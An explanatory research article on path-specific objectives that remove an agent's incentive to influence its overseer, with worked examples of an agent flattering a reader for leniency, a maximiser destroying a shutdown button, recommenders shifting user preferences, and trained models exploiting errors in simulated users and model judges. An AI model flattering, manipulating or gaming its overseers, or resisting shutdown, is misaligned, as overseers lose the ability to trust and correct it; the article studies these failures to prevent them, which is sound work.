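# How influence on overseers leaks back into agents built to ignore it

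## What it means to cut an agent's influence through its overseer

Path severance is a way of building an artificial agent so that it gains nothing from influencing whoever judges it. Researchers have proposed several such methods, under various names, since at least 2016. An agent, in this literature, is a system that picks actions to get a high score. Sometimes a formula computes the score from the state of the world. For many tasks nobody can write the formula, so developers have a judge supply the score instead. The judge could be a person who rates answers, a user who clicks on some posts and skips others, or a second AI system that grades the first. This judge is called an *overseer*.

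An overseer has to look at what the agent did before judging it, and looking can change the overseer. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of social media. People read a post before they decide whether to "like" it, so a system scored on likes can raise its score by making readers emotional. Stronger supervision only partly solves this problem. Giving the human a second AI system as an adviser, one that points out errors and warns of manipulation, makes manipulation harder. But the agent's behaviour still affects its feedback through the human's preferences, so the agent can still gain by shifting them, and it can now also gain by deceiving the adviser.

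Path severance leaves the overseer in place but removes the agent's reward for influencing them. The designers pick a *cut variable*, written Z, such as the overseer's opinions, and arrange the agent's objective so that effects running through Z do not count. If the cut works, the agent may still change Z, but doing so never improves its score.

### A report and its reader

A small example, constructed here for illustration, will serve throughout. An agent writes a report, and an overseer reads it and gives it a score. The agent can write a careful report, with quality q = 1, or a flattering one, with q = 0. Flattery also makes the overseer lenient (Z = 1), while care leaves the overseer as before (Z = 0). The score is

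score = q + 2Z.

The careful report scores 1 + 0 = 1 and the flattering report scores 0 + 2 = 2. An agent that maximises the score therefore chooses the flattering report, even though the score has no term for flattery.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) explains why rewriting the score, say by subtracting points for leniency, often fails as a remedy. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* when it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily push it somewhere bad. A person's political beliefs might be an example. There may be no defensible ranking of beliefs to write into a reward, and even where one exists, we may not trust the designers to state it correctly. The law may also forbid a reward of this kind, as with deliberate influence on a market price. If Z is the mechanism that delivers the reward, an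 agent that tampers with it may also remove the penalty for tampering. Leaving Z out of the formula doesn't help either, because an agent can use Z to influence the things that the formula does mention.

### Causal influence diagrams

The case for cutting, and most of the analysis of leaks, relies on causal influence diagrams. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a directed graph without cycles that has three kinds of node. A decision node, drawn as a square, stands for the agent's choice. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, stands for a quantity that the agent is to maximise, and no arrows leave it. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, stand for everything else in the model. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, except that an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it chooses.

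The report example has four nodes: a square for the choice of report (A), circles for q and Z, and a diamond for the score. Two paths lead from A to the score, A → q → score and A → Z → score. The designers accept the first path and want to remove the second.

A diagram records only which variables depend on which. Every node except the decision also has a structural function, which computes the node's value from the nodes that point to it and a random term. Each node has its own random term, representing whatever the model leaves out. The agent's policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. Given the structural functions, the policy and the values of the random terms determine the value of every variable. The report example has no random terms, and its functions are the ones already given.

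Given these functions, we can work out what would happen under changes that never occur. The notation do(X = x), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention that replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Seeing that the overseer is lenient is a reason to suspect a flattering report, but making the overseer lenient by do(Z = 1) reveals nothing about the report. Z(a) denotes the value that Z takes under do(A = a).

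The cut depends on a quantity in which different parts of the model follow from different actions. U(a, Z(d)) is the total score when the agent takes action a but Z has the value it would have had under another action d. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects test results partly through attendance and partly in other ways. The quantity here is how well the students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. No actual class is ever in that situation, but the quantity is well defined once the functions are known, and it isolates the part of the effect that goes through attendance.

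### When an agent gains by controlling a variable

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on Z if it can score better by changing Z, because Z lies on a causal path from its action to its score. In the exact version that Everitt and colleagues give, the incentive is present when, under every optimal policy, the expected score changes if Z alone takes the value it would have had under a different decision d:

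E[U(a, Z(d))] ≠ E[U(a, Z(a))],

where a is the action that the optimal policy picks and both expectations take the agent's observations as given. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, offer a picture for this. Imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one of which affects the world only through Z while the other affects it in all remaining ways. The incentive exists if the first copy makes a difference to the score. In the report example the best action is flattery, which scores 2. Keep the second copy at "flattering" and switch the first to "careful", and q stays at 0 while Z drops to 0. The score falls from 2 to 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's leniency.

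We can tell from the diagram alone, without this arithmetic, where such incentives can arise. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. The "only if" direction has a short proof. Suppose there is no such path through Z. Then either no directed path leads from the decision to Z, so Z(d) = Z(a) for every d, or no directed path leads from Z to the score, so Z does not affect the score. In both cases the two expectations are equal.

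The other half is to show that any diagram with the path is compatible with some model in which the incentive exists. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, constructs such a model. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The best decision is 1, which scores 1. If Z instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, the score drops to 0.

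The theorem is more informative when there is no path, because then no choice of numbers could produce an incentive. A path shows only that some choice of numbers would. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. They also acknowledge that it assumes a correct diagram, and much of what follows depends on that assumption.

The path must begin at the decision because an agent may benefit from something it cannot influence. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, as Carey and colleagues point out, but if the program cannot bring this about, knowing that it would benefit does little to help us predict how it will play. Likewise, the lecturer in their example would benefit from having fewer ill students but cannot change how many are ill. An agent can both benefit from its overseer's opinion and influence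 it. Tasks with many steps have more variables of this kind. *MONA* (2025), which proposes training agents with short horizons, applies the same test to ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) in its proof, and finds a control incentive on every state and every reward from the current action onwards.

### Holding the overseer fixed

To remove the incentive, one can remove the path. In the real world the path is there to stay, since the overseer will go on reading the reports. The proposal of Farquhar and colleagues is to remove it from the objective. They build on Pearl's notion of a path-specific effect, which is the effect that one variable has on another along some chosen routes, while the remaining routes behave as if nothing had changed. "Nothing had changed" needs a reference point, and so the designers choose a *default action*, written ā. The *path-specific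 objective* for an action a is then, up to a constant that is the same for all actions,

V(a) = U(a, Z(ā)).

This is the return the agent would get from action a if Z had the value it takes under the default action. We can call it the *severed objective*, since it is the score that remains after the cut.

If the default in the report example is the careful report, then Z(ā) = 0, and the sums come out as follows.

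| Report | q | Actual Z | Ordinary score | Severed score (Z held at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flattering | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Care now wins by 1. If the designers had chosen flattery as the default, the severed scores would have been 3 and 2, with the same margin. The margins match because leniency adds the same bonus to any report in this example, but in general the choice of default matters.

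The severed objective removes the incentive because it uses the same value of Z to score every action. Under the ordinary score, the difference between any two actions a and b is U(a, Z(a)) − U(b, Z(b)), which includes whatever each action does to Z. Under the severed objective, the difference is U(a, Z(ā)) − U(b, Z(ā)), and neither a nor b affects Z(ā). If a new trick made a far more effective at softening the overseer and changed nothing else, Z(a) would go up, but the ranking of the actions would stay the same because Z(a) does not appear in the severed objective. The incentive also disappears under the formal definition. In the modified model, Z does not respond to the decision, so replacing its value with the value it would have had under another decision changes nothing. The two expectations are therefore equal, and the inequality that defines the incentive fails.

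This argument holds under two conditions. First, indirect routes to Z must also be cut. In a task with several steps, an agent can act on another part of the world that later affects Z, so Farquhar and colleagues delete the arrows into Z from the rest of the state as well as those from the agent's present and future actions. Second, the value assumed for Z must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action. Otherwise, the action can affect the score through the assumed value, which restores the incentive. When both conditions hold and the model is exact, the guarantee is a theorem and rules out leaks.

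Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a toy world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path, whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. For the severed agent, the designers fix the person's position at "on the path" when they evaluate actions, so the short way looks worthless even after a push, and the agent goes the long way. The researchers also tried a version that acts at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then takes the short way, because the person is now actually in the river. A severed agent therefore still responds to the state in which it finds Z, but it has no reason to bring that state about.

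Taylor (2016) described the idea earlier, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, crediting it to the researcher Chris Olah and working through an example with a shutdown button. An agent can make ten paperclips, after which a human presses the button, or it can destroy the button first and make nine. It can also shut itself down, or press the button and then shut down. Paperclips count only if nobody presses the button. If the button is pressed, the agent scores best by having shut down. An ordinary maximiser would therefore destroy the button. An agent that has to treat the button's state as given would lose a paperclip by destroying it and gain nothing. However, when Taylor derives the assumed state of the button from the agent's own behaviour, no single action is optimal, and the only stable solution is a mixture of making ten paperclips and shutting down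 immediately. The payoffs in the example make that mixture half and half. The agent no longer tries to destroy the button, but this is probably not the behaviour a designer had in mind.

### Side effects and leaks

An agent with no incentive to influence its overseer may still do so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to distinguish intended outcomes from side effects. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To test whether he intended an outcome, suppose it were guaranteed even if he did something else. Bob would leave the garage alone if the insurance money were coming anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a *side effect*. Ward and colleagues prove that intention in this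 sense has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive.

The same question separates the cases in the report example. If the overseer were guaranteed to be lenient whatever the agent wrote, the careful report would score 1 + 2 = 3 under the ordinary objective, more than flattery ever did. The agent would then stop flattering, which shows that it flattered to get leniency. Under the severed objective, the guarantee changes no scores. Careful reports may also make the overseer more trusting over the years, but if that trust doesn't raise the agent's score, it is a side effect and the cut has fully worked as intended.

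A *leak* differs from a side effect in that the agent is once again selected or motivated to exploit influence that the cut was meant to remove. Neither the size of the influence nor the harm it does distinguishes the two, since side effects can be large and harmful and a leak can be small. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that side effects can do harm. Their method is safe only if Z is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable Z to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They consider it an open problem to prove that any given system is stable.

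One of their own experiments shows a system without it. They simulated a set of neural networks that recommend articles and score a point for each click. The simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. The researchers treated the users' preferences as the cut variable. Three versions of the cut slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate ones caused more, because an accurate system shows people the same topics again and again. An auditor who looked only at the preferences might mistake this drift for a leak, but the simulation was built so that good service alone would change them.

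Impact measures try to limit side effects by penalising any change in Z. Carey shows that such a penalty makes the score depend on Z, which adds an arrow from Z to utility and so creates an instrumental control incentive that the severed objective did not have. A recommender under this penalty has reason to stop its users from developing new interests. The penalty is sometimes still the better choice, for instance when the designers know how Z should behave and want the agent to defend it against third parties. But it does not make an agent indifferent to its overseer, because it gives the agent a reason to keep the overseer's opinions where they are.

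### Where designers make the cut, and how influence returns

Designers can apply the severed objective in the agent's training feedback or in its planning. In *reward-based severance*, they train the agent on scores computed as if Z had kept its default value, or on feedback with a similar effect, and training then favours whatever behaviour does well on those scores. Decoupled approval, which gives feedback on an action other than the one the agent took, belongs here. In *planner-based severance*, the agent chooses by predicting the results of its options with a model of the world, and the designers alter that model so that Z does not respond to the agent's action. Counterfactual planning is the main example. Carey describes the agent's task under a path-specific objective as "imagining that it cannot influence" the variable, which is close to a literal description of what a planner does.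 An agent trained on modified scores need not imagine anything, because it has only the habits that those scores reinforced.

The difference matters because an incentive is defined relative to a diagram, and more than one diagram can describe the same machine. Carey gives an example that he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learner is an agent that learns to estimate the future reward of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole learner as an agent that maximises reward, the future state of the world passes the test for an instrumental control incentive. If it treats only the function that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the effect on the future state counts as a side effect. The machine is the same in both cases, and any harmful influence may be just as finely tuned to the agent's objective. So a diagram with no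 path through Z is good evidence about an agent only if the agent is optimising what the diagram shows.

Influence can return in three ways even when the designers have made the right kind of cut. First, nobody can observe the value that Z would have had under an action the agent did not take, so the designers need a *simulator*, meaning any model that estimates the severed objective, and its errors may favour flattery. Second, the designers may have left uncut a *proxy variable*, which carries much of the same information as Z, so an agent rewarded for moving the proxy also moves Z. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) raised this objection to an early version of the method. Third, the diagram may omit a *side channel*, a real route from action to score, as when the flattered overseer recommends the report to a colleague who also has a say in the score. In the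 report example, the agent again does better by flattering if the influence that returns by any of these routes gives flattery an advantage of more than one point.

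## Errors in the simulator that supplies the counterfactual

No experiment on a single case can directly measure the severed score of a flattering report. The designers would have to give an overseer the careful report, see how lenient the overseer was afterwards, and then have the same person read the flattering report as if they had never seen the careful one. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) calls a quantity like U(a, Z(ā)) a *cross-world* counterfactual because it combines what happens under one action with what happens under another.

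Averages over many cases are sometimes within reach. In the report example the action affects q and Z directly, and we can suppose that separate, independent random terms act on each. The designers can then run two experiments. In one they hand out the default report and record how often each value of Z occurs. In the other they hand out report a, set Z themselves, and record the score. Putting the two together gives

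E[U(a, Z(ā))] = Σ_z E[U | do(A = a, Z = z)] · P(Z = z | do(A = ā)).

This recipe depends on the shape of the diagram, and in most tasks with more than one step the shape is wrong for it.

### When experiments cannot settle the severed score

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the exact condition under which experiments can determine the effect that remains when designers block some arrows in a diagram and leave the others open. No set of experiments can determine it if an open path leads from the action to some other variable W, and both an open path and a blocked path lead from W to the score. If there is no such variable, and no hidden common causes connect the variables in the diagram, experiments are enough.

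Suppose the agent first chooses a method A for investigating a question, and let W = 1 if the investigation reaches a firm conclusion. A firm conclusion is useful, so the designers accept the path A → W → score. It also pleases the overseer, which creates a second path, A → W → Z → score, and the designers cut this one at the arrow from W to Z. The severed objective now needs W to take its value under the chosen method on the direct path to the score, and its value under the default method on the path through Z. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness*.

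Their proof uses two models that agree on every experiment. Relabelled for this example, the models have three equally likely kinds of case:

| Case | Model 1: W under default | Model 1: W under alternative | Model 2: W under default | Model 2: W under alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Z copies W, and the score is 1 unless W, Z and a fair coin all come up 0. In both models the default method reaches a firm conclusion two times in three and the alternative one time in three, so experiments cannot distinguish them. But the severed score of the alternative depends on whether there is a case in which W would be 0 under both methods. Model 1 has no such case, so the severed score is 1. In model 2 this happens in case 3, so the severed score is 1 − (1/3)(1/2) = 5/6. The default method scores 5/6 in both models. The designers therefore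 cannot learn from any number of experiments whether the alternative is better than the default or only as good.

Farquhar and colleagues note that this condition arises for path-specific objectives whenever they cover more than one step. The agent's first action changes the rest of the world, which affects both later rewards and the later value of Z.

Extra assumptions can fill the gap. If the designers assume that the alternative never succeeds where the default would have failed, they rule out model 1 in the table and get 5/6. If they assume that the values of W in the two worlds are independent, they get 1 − (2/3)(1/3)(1/2) = 8/9. *Mediated probabilities of causation*, a paper on medical statistics, uses both kinds of assumption and describes cross-world independence as strong and impossible to enforce even in a randomised experiment. Avin and colleagues note that the problem disappears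 in linear models.

Two other approaches avoid assumptions about pairs of worlds. Robins and colleagues propose splitting the action into two components, one that acts on Z and one that acts on everything else. Their example is a nicotine-free cigarette, which separates the effect of nicotine from that of smoke. An agent's report might similarly split into tone and content, and the designers could then test careful tone with flattering content on real readers. The split identifies the effect only if no variable responds directly to both components. The second approach changes the effect being estimated. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes effects that set the intermediate variable to a random draw from its distribution under the reference condition, instead of the value it would have had in the same case. Such effects remain identifiable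 in settings like this one, and in the example the draw also gives 8/9. Path severance loses little from this substitution, because a random draw that ignores the agent's action removes the control incentive just as well.

In a simulator, by contrast, the designers can fix the random terms, run the world once under ā and once under a, and compare the outcomes. The result is correct for the simulated world, but it applies to the real world only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

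### Three ways to set the cut variable

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to choose the value z̄ that stands in for Z. Write s_t for the rest of the state at the time of the decision and z_t for the current value of Z. The most principled is the *policy baseline*,

z̄ ~ p_π̄(Z_{t+n} | s_t, z_t),

which draws Z, n steps ahead, from the distribution it would have if a trusted default policy π̄ were in charge from now on. To compute it, the designers need a model of the whole environment, since they must roll the world forward under π̄ and average over everything that might happen along the way. The *state baseline*,

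z̄ ~ p̂(Z_{t+n} | s_t, z_t),

replaces that model with a rule p̂ for how Z usually develops. It needs knowledge of the overseer's habits but no default policy. The *fixed state*, z̄ = z_t, needs only a measurement of Z and a reason to expect that Z would not have moved much. (All three start again from the current state at each decision, which matters for influence carried over from earlier steps.) If the designers instead draw z̄ from the agent's own policy, they get the ordinary objective back, incentive included.

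In the recommender experiment described earlier, the policy baseline simulated users who saw random articles. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and the fixed state used the users' initial preferences. The policy baseline reduced drift slightly more than the two cruder methods, and all three added less than 15% to training time. But the experimenters took their users from an existing simulation whose rules they knew exactly, so the experiment tested the baselines with a perfect simulator.

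### Which errors let influence back in

Farquhar and colleagues point out that all three baselines remove the control incentive even when they are inaccurate, because the agent's action does not affect z̄. In the report example, a wrong value of z̄, like a different default, adds the same bonus to both reports, so the careful report still scores 1 higher. If leniency also changed how much quality counts, the error could alter the ranking, but the agent would still gain nothing by making the overseer more lenient. The incentive to influence the overseer returns when the error depends on the agent's action.

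The most direct error is an estimate of Z that depends on the action. Suppose a fraction λ of the report's effect on leniency gets into the estimate, so that z̄ = λZ(a). The careful report still scores 1 and the flattering one scores 2λ, so flattery wins once λ exceeds one half. Designers can easily make this mistake by accident. They might measure the overseer's "normal" mood with a questionnaire that the overseer fills in after reading the report. Or they might ask a language model to grade the report as an unflattered overseer would. The model has to read the flattery to grade the report, and nothing in its construction keeps the flattery from affecting the leniency it assumes.

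A subtler error comes from combinations of action and Z that never occur in the data. Statisticians rule these out with a *positivity* assumption: *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* requires that the values the intermediate variable takes under one condition also have some chance of occurring under the other. The report example violates this. Every overseer who read flattery became lenient, and every overseer who read a careful report did not. A model fitted to these data sees only two points, a careful report with Z = 0 that scored 1 and a flattering report with Z = 1 that scored 2. Any formula of the form

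score = c + (1 − c)q + (2 − c)Z

fits both points perfectly, whatever the value of c. The true formula has c = 0. But the severed score of flattery, with q = 0 and Z = 0, is exactly c, so a model that happens to settle on c = 1.5 ranks flattery above care. More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would a test on held-out data, because the held-out points would be the same two.

Errors can also compound over the horizon. If a simulator gets each step right with probability 1 − δ, given that it has been right so far, it is still right after n steps with probability (1 − δ)^n. At δ = 0.02, that is 36% after 50 steps. The forecast of Z under the default policy is the same for all actions, so its drift does not favour any of them. But the simulator must also forecast the rest of the world under each possible action, and those forecasts drift differently. An agent can then score well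 by steering into states where the simulator's errors inflate the score. Using the fixed state avoids forecasting Z, but its value goes stale.

The designers may fit the simulated overseer to data that the agent has already shaped. Suppose a year of flattering reports has taught real overseers to treat praise as a sign of good work. A simulator fitted to that year's grades will give credit for praise even when the designers set leniency to its default, and if the credit is more than one point, the agent will do better by flattering. Freezing the simulator before the agent starts work prevents this, but the simulator then has no data on the kinds of report that the agent later learns to write. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) lists the same difficulty among the limits of its method, because the simulator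 has to stay realistic while training changes the assistant's behaviour.

### What a small error permits

It is tempting to think that a sufficiently accurate simulator makes all this harmless. For the agent's performance that is roughly true. Let V(a) be the true severed score, let V̂(a) be the simulator's estimate, and suppose no estimate is off by more than e. The agent picks the action â with the highest estimate, while the best action is a*. Then

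V(â) ≥ V̂(â) − e ≥ V̂(a*) − e ≥ V(a*) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step uses the fact that â has the highest estimate. So the agent loses at most 2e on the severed objective. In the report example the margin is 1, so the agent chooses care with any simulator whose e is below one half.

The inequality does not contain Z(â), so it puts no limit on how far the chosen action moves the overseer. Suppose the example has a third report, whose quality and true severed score are both 0.95, and which wins the overseer's lasting devotion (Z = 10). With e = 0.05, the simulator may score the careful report at 0.95 and the devotion report at 1.00, and the agent then chooses devotion. It loses only 0.05 on the objective, and would lose the same amount if Z were 1,000. A small error also doesn't guarantee a weak incentive. Suppose the simulator's error is e·Z(a)/(1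 + Z(a)), which is always below e. Among reports of equal quality, the agent then always prefers the one that influences the overseer more. With a perfect simulator, it would be indifferent among them, and any influence would be a side effect.

A second result concerns how hard the agent searches. Suppose n options have the same true severed score and the simulator's errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The option with the highest estimate is then the one with the largest error. The probability that all n errors lie below x is Φ(x/σ)^n, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the mean of the largest works out at about 1.5σ for n = 10 and 3.2σ for n = 1,000. A short argument shows how it grows. For any t > 0,

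exp(t·E[max]) ≤ E[exp(t·max)] ≤ n·exp(t²σ²/2),

and taking logarithms with t = √(2 ln n)/σ gives E[max] ≤ σ√(2 ln n). An unbiased simulator thus overrates the winner, by an amount that grows slowly but without limit as the search widens. If the options also differ in true quality, with a normal spread of standard deviation τ, a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's apparent lead is error.

Selecting the draft with the highest estimate can bring influence back even when the simulator's errors are unbiased. The errors are likely to be larger where data are missing, and data are missing for the severed scores of influential actions. Suppose the agent drafts n careful reports and n flattering ones. The standard deviation of the simulator's error, σ, is 0.2 for the careful drafts, which resemble the data, and 0.6 for the flattering ones, whose severed scores nobody has observed. With n = 10, the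 highest estimate averages 1.31 among the careful drafts and 0.92 among the flattering ones. With n = 1,000, the averages are 1.65 and 1.94, so flattery now wins solely because the agent searched more drafts with the same simulator.

The mechanism does not require training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gathers evidence that agents exploit errors in a score whether developers update the model's weights, pick the best of several outputs or search over prompts. In one case, a system passed 68.1% of 47 contract-analysis problems under clean conditions and 100% once it exploited its evaluator.

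### A learned model of preference shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to learn the counterfactual from data. They trained a neural network on users' past choices to predict how preferences would shift under a recommender not yet deployed. Since nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, they also simulated the "real" users, using an economic model in which people drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They gave the network only the data a company would have, which was the items offered and the items chosen. The dataset had 10,000 histories of ten steps each, and they used a quarter of these for validation.

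They valued each recommender's output in three ways: by the preferences users actually developed, by users' initial preferences, and by the preferences users would have developed under a random recommender. The last two closely resemble a fixed state and a policy baseline. They then trained one recommender inside the learned simulator on actual engagement alone, and another on the sum of all three values, which penalises preference shifts.

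| Value of the chosen items under | Engagement only: estimated | Engagement only: true | Penalised: estimated | Penalised: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 6.49 | 6.40 | 5.78 | 5.48 |
| Initial preferences | −0.80 | −1.24 | 4.94 | 5.61 |
| Preferences under a random recommender | 1.48 | −1.83 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
| Sum | 7.17 | 3.36 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

Carroll and colleagues correctly stress that the learned model ranked the two recommenders in the right order. But its estimate of the manipulative recommender's total was more than twice the true value, and nearly all of the error lies in the row for the random recommender. The model was almost exactly right on ordinary engagement, so an auditor who checked it against observable behaviour would have found nothing wrong.

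Selection for error cannot explain that row, because the engagement-only recommender was not trained on the simulator's estimates. More likely, this recommender pushed users into histories unlike those in the data. For the penalised recommender, which was trained on the estimates, the simulator's total was slightly too low. This is evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of the selection result, but the recommenders chose among only six kinds of slate at each step, which left little room to search for errors.

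### Simulated users and judges against real people

Developers now often use a language model to simulate a person, either by playing a user or by grading the output. Several studies from 2026 measure how much these simulations differ from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, all playing the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers were more polite, volunteered more information and complained less. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people.

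When the researchers examined GPT-5.1 as a rater, they found that it overrated the quality of the interaction by 18% of the scale and slightly underrated task success. This is a problem for path severance because a simulated overseer that overrates manner errs in the direction that favours flattery. More capable models were not reliably more faithful. The errors also vary by simulator and population. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates on retail tasks from the same benchmark varied by up to 9 percentage points with the choice of simulator, and that simulated users were least accurate at representing speakers of African American and Indian English.

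Those tests used agents that had not been trained against the simulators. Suh and colleagues started with a small language model as the assistant and trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user from one copy to the next. They had 283 people compare the resulting assistants on writing tasks. Training against a model prompted to play a user raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With people, that assistant won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained one, which is indistinguishable from no gain. An assistant trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%.

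In the same experiment, when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9, against 82.5 for the one trained on human data. In a related comparison, which used a role-playing simulator that opened with real users' first messages, the gap between the two assistants widened with each turn, as one would expect if errors compound. A larger fine-tuned simulator helped, but using a larger model for the role-play brought no significant improvement, so the role-playing simulator's problem was not a lack of fluency.

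Simulated judges can also give higher scores as answers get worse. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small models on school mathematics problems, with rewards from a fixed judge that did not see the correct answers. With a mid-sized judge, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while true accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. With a smaller judge, acceptance reached 1.00 and accuracy fell to 0.02. Judges that were initially better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones were exploited less severely. In a control run, rewards based on the correct answers raised the accuracy of the larger of the two trained models by about five points but gave the smaller one no detectable gain, so the judge does not fully explain the smaller model's lack of improvement. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable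 LLM Post-Training*, found that the training judge's score can rise while a stronger reference judge's score falls, and that a judge's agreement with the reference on a fixed test set does not predict this.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a judge whose agreement coefficient with human annotators was 0.786 on 150 responses, close to the 0.807 among the humans themselves. The responses were fixed, so the figure describes the judge before anyone optimises against it and gives less reassurance about its agreement with humans on new outputs afterwards.

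Training against a simulator sometimes produces real gains. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a system called UserRL whose improvements from simulated users held up in tests with people, but it warns that real users are often vague where simulated ones cooperate. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of four model judges preferred the trained system to its predecessor in 63.3% of comparisons. A majority of human raters preferred the trained system in 50.7% of comparisons and the predecessor in only 8.7%, and called the rest ties. The test was small and the raters were not experts, but the model judges were right that the system had improved, though they overstated by how much.

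These experiments are good evidence that optimisation finds a simulator's errors. But none of them cut a causal path, and the trained systems mostly gained worthless points rather than power over people. We can only infer from the arguments above that optimisation would also find the particular errors that reward influence on an overseer.

### Pessimism, ensembles and bounds

If the designers know roughly how wrong the simulator may be about each action, they can be pessimistic and have the agent maximise V̂(a) − e(a), where e(a) bounds the error for that action. The earlier argument then gives

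V(â) ≥ V̂(â) − e(â) ≥ V̂(a*) − e(a*) ≥ V(a*) − 2e(a*).

This is an improvement because the loss now depends only on the error at the best action, so large errors about flattery no longer increase it. In the example with 1,000 drafts of each kind, subtracting three standard deviations leaves the best careful draft at 1.05 and the best flattering one at 0.14. But the method needs a reliable e(a), and a model fitted to the two points in the report example would not show that its value of c was arbitrary. The penalty also discourages good but unusual reports. And Z(â) still does not appear in the inequality, so pessimism protects the objective but does not limit influence among actions that score nearly the same.

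An ensemble of simulators is a common way to estimate e(a), or to average the errors out. If k simulators have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ between any two, their average has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k),

which never drops below ρσ² however many simulators the designers add. With ρ = 0.5, even an infinite ensemble keeps 71% of the original standard deviation. Errors that all members share also cause no disagreement among them, so disagreement gives no warning. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ensembles of reward models reduce exploitation without ending it, in part for this reason, and finds that a jury of judges keeps a doubt its members share. The simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues tested suggest that ρ is high, since most of the general-purpose models erred on the side of making the agent's job easy.

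Designers can also compute bounds on the severed score, using the range of values that the experiments allow, without assuming how the two worlds fit together. In the investigation example, the experiments determine how often W is 0 under each method, so the chance that it is 0 under both lies between 0 and 1/3. The severed score of the alternative therefore lies between 5/6 and 1, and Avin's two models give the two endpoints. This range is narrow enough to show that the alternative is no worse than the default. Over a long horizon, with many variables like W, the range may be too wide to rank any options.

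Zhou and colleagues recommend a more direct safeguard, which is to repeat a smaller set of simulated tasks with people. Designers of a severed agent should do this too, but they can check only part of the simulation this way. They can measure how lenient overseers are after the default report, and how overseers with their actual leniency score the agent's reports. They can't measure how an overseer would score a flattering report without becoming more lenient from reading it, unless they can separate the flattery from the rest of the report.

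## Variables that move with the cut one

An overseer's leniency rarely changes alone. A lenient overseer may also write friendlier messages, reply faster and ask fewer questions. If the designers hold leniency fixed but leave these other variables in the simulator, its estimates can still reflect how the report affected the overseer, and the agent can again gain by flattering the overseer. This can happen even when the simulator fits all the available data perfectly.

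### The frozen preference model

The problem came up early with recommender systems. Carey and colleagues consider an algorithm that chooses posts for a user and scores a point for each click, so it can gain by changing the user's opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Farquhar and colleagues call this design a *frozen preference model* and class it as a fixed-state cut. The algorithm still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it delivers content people want.

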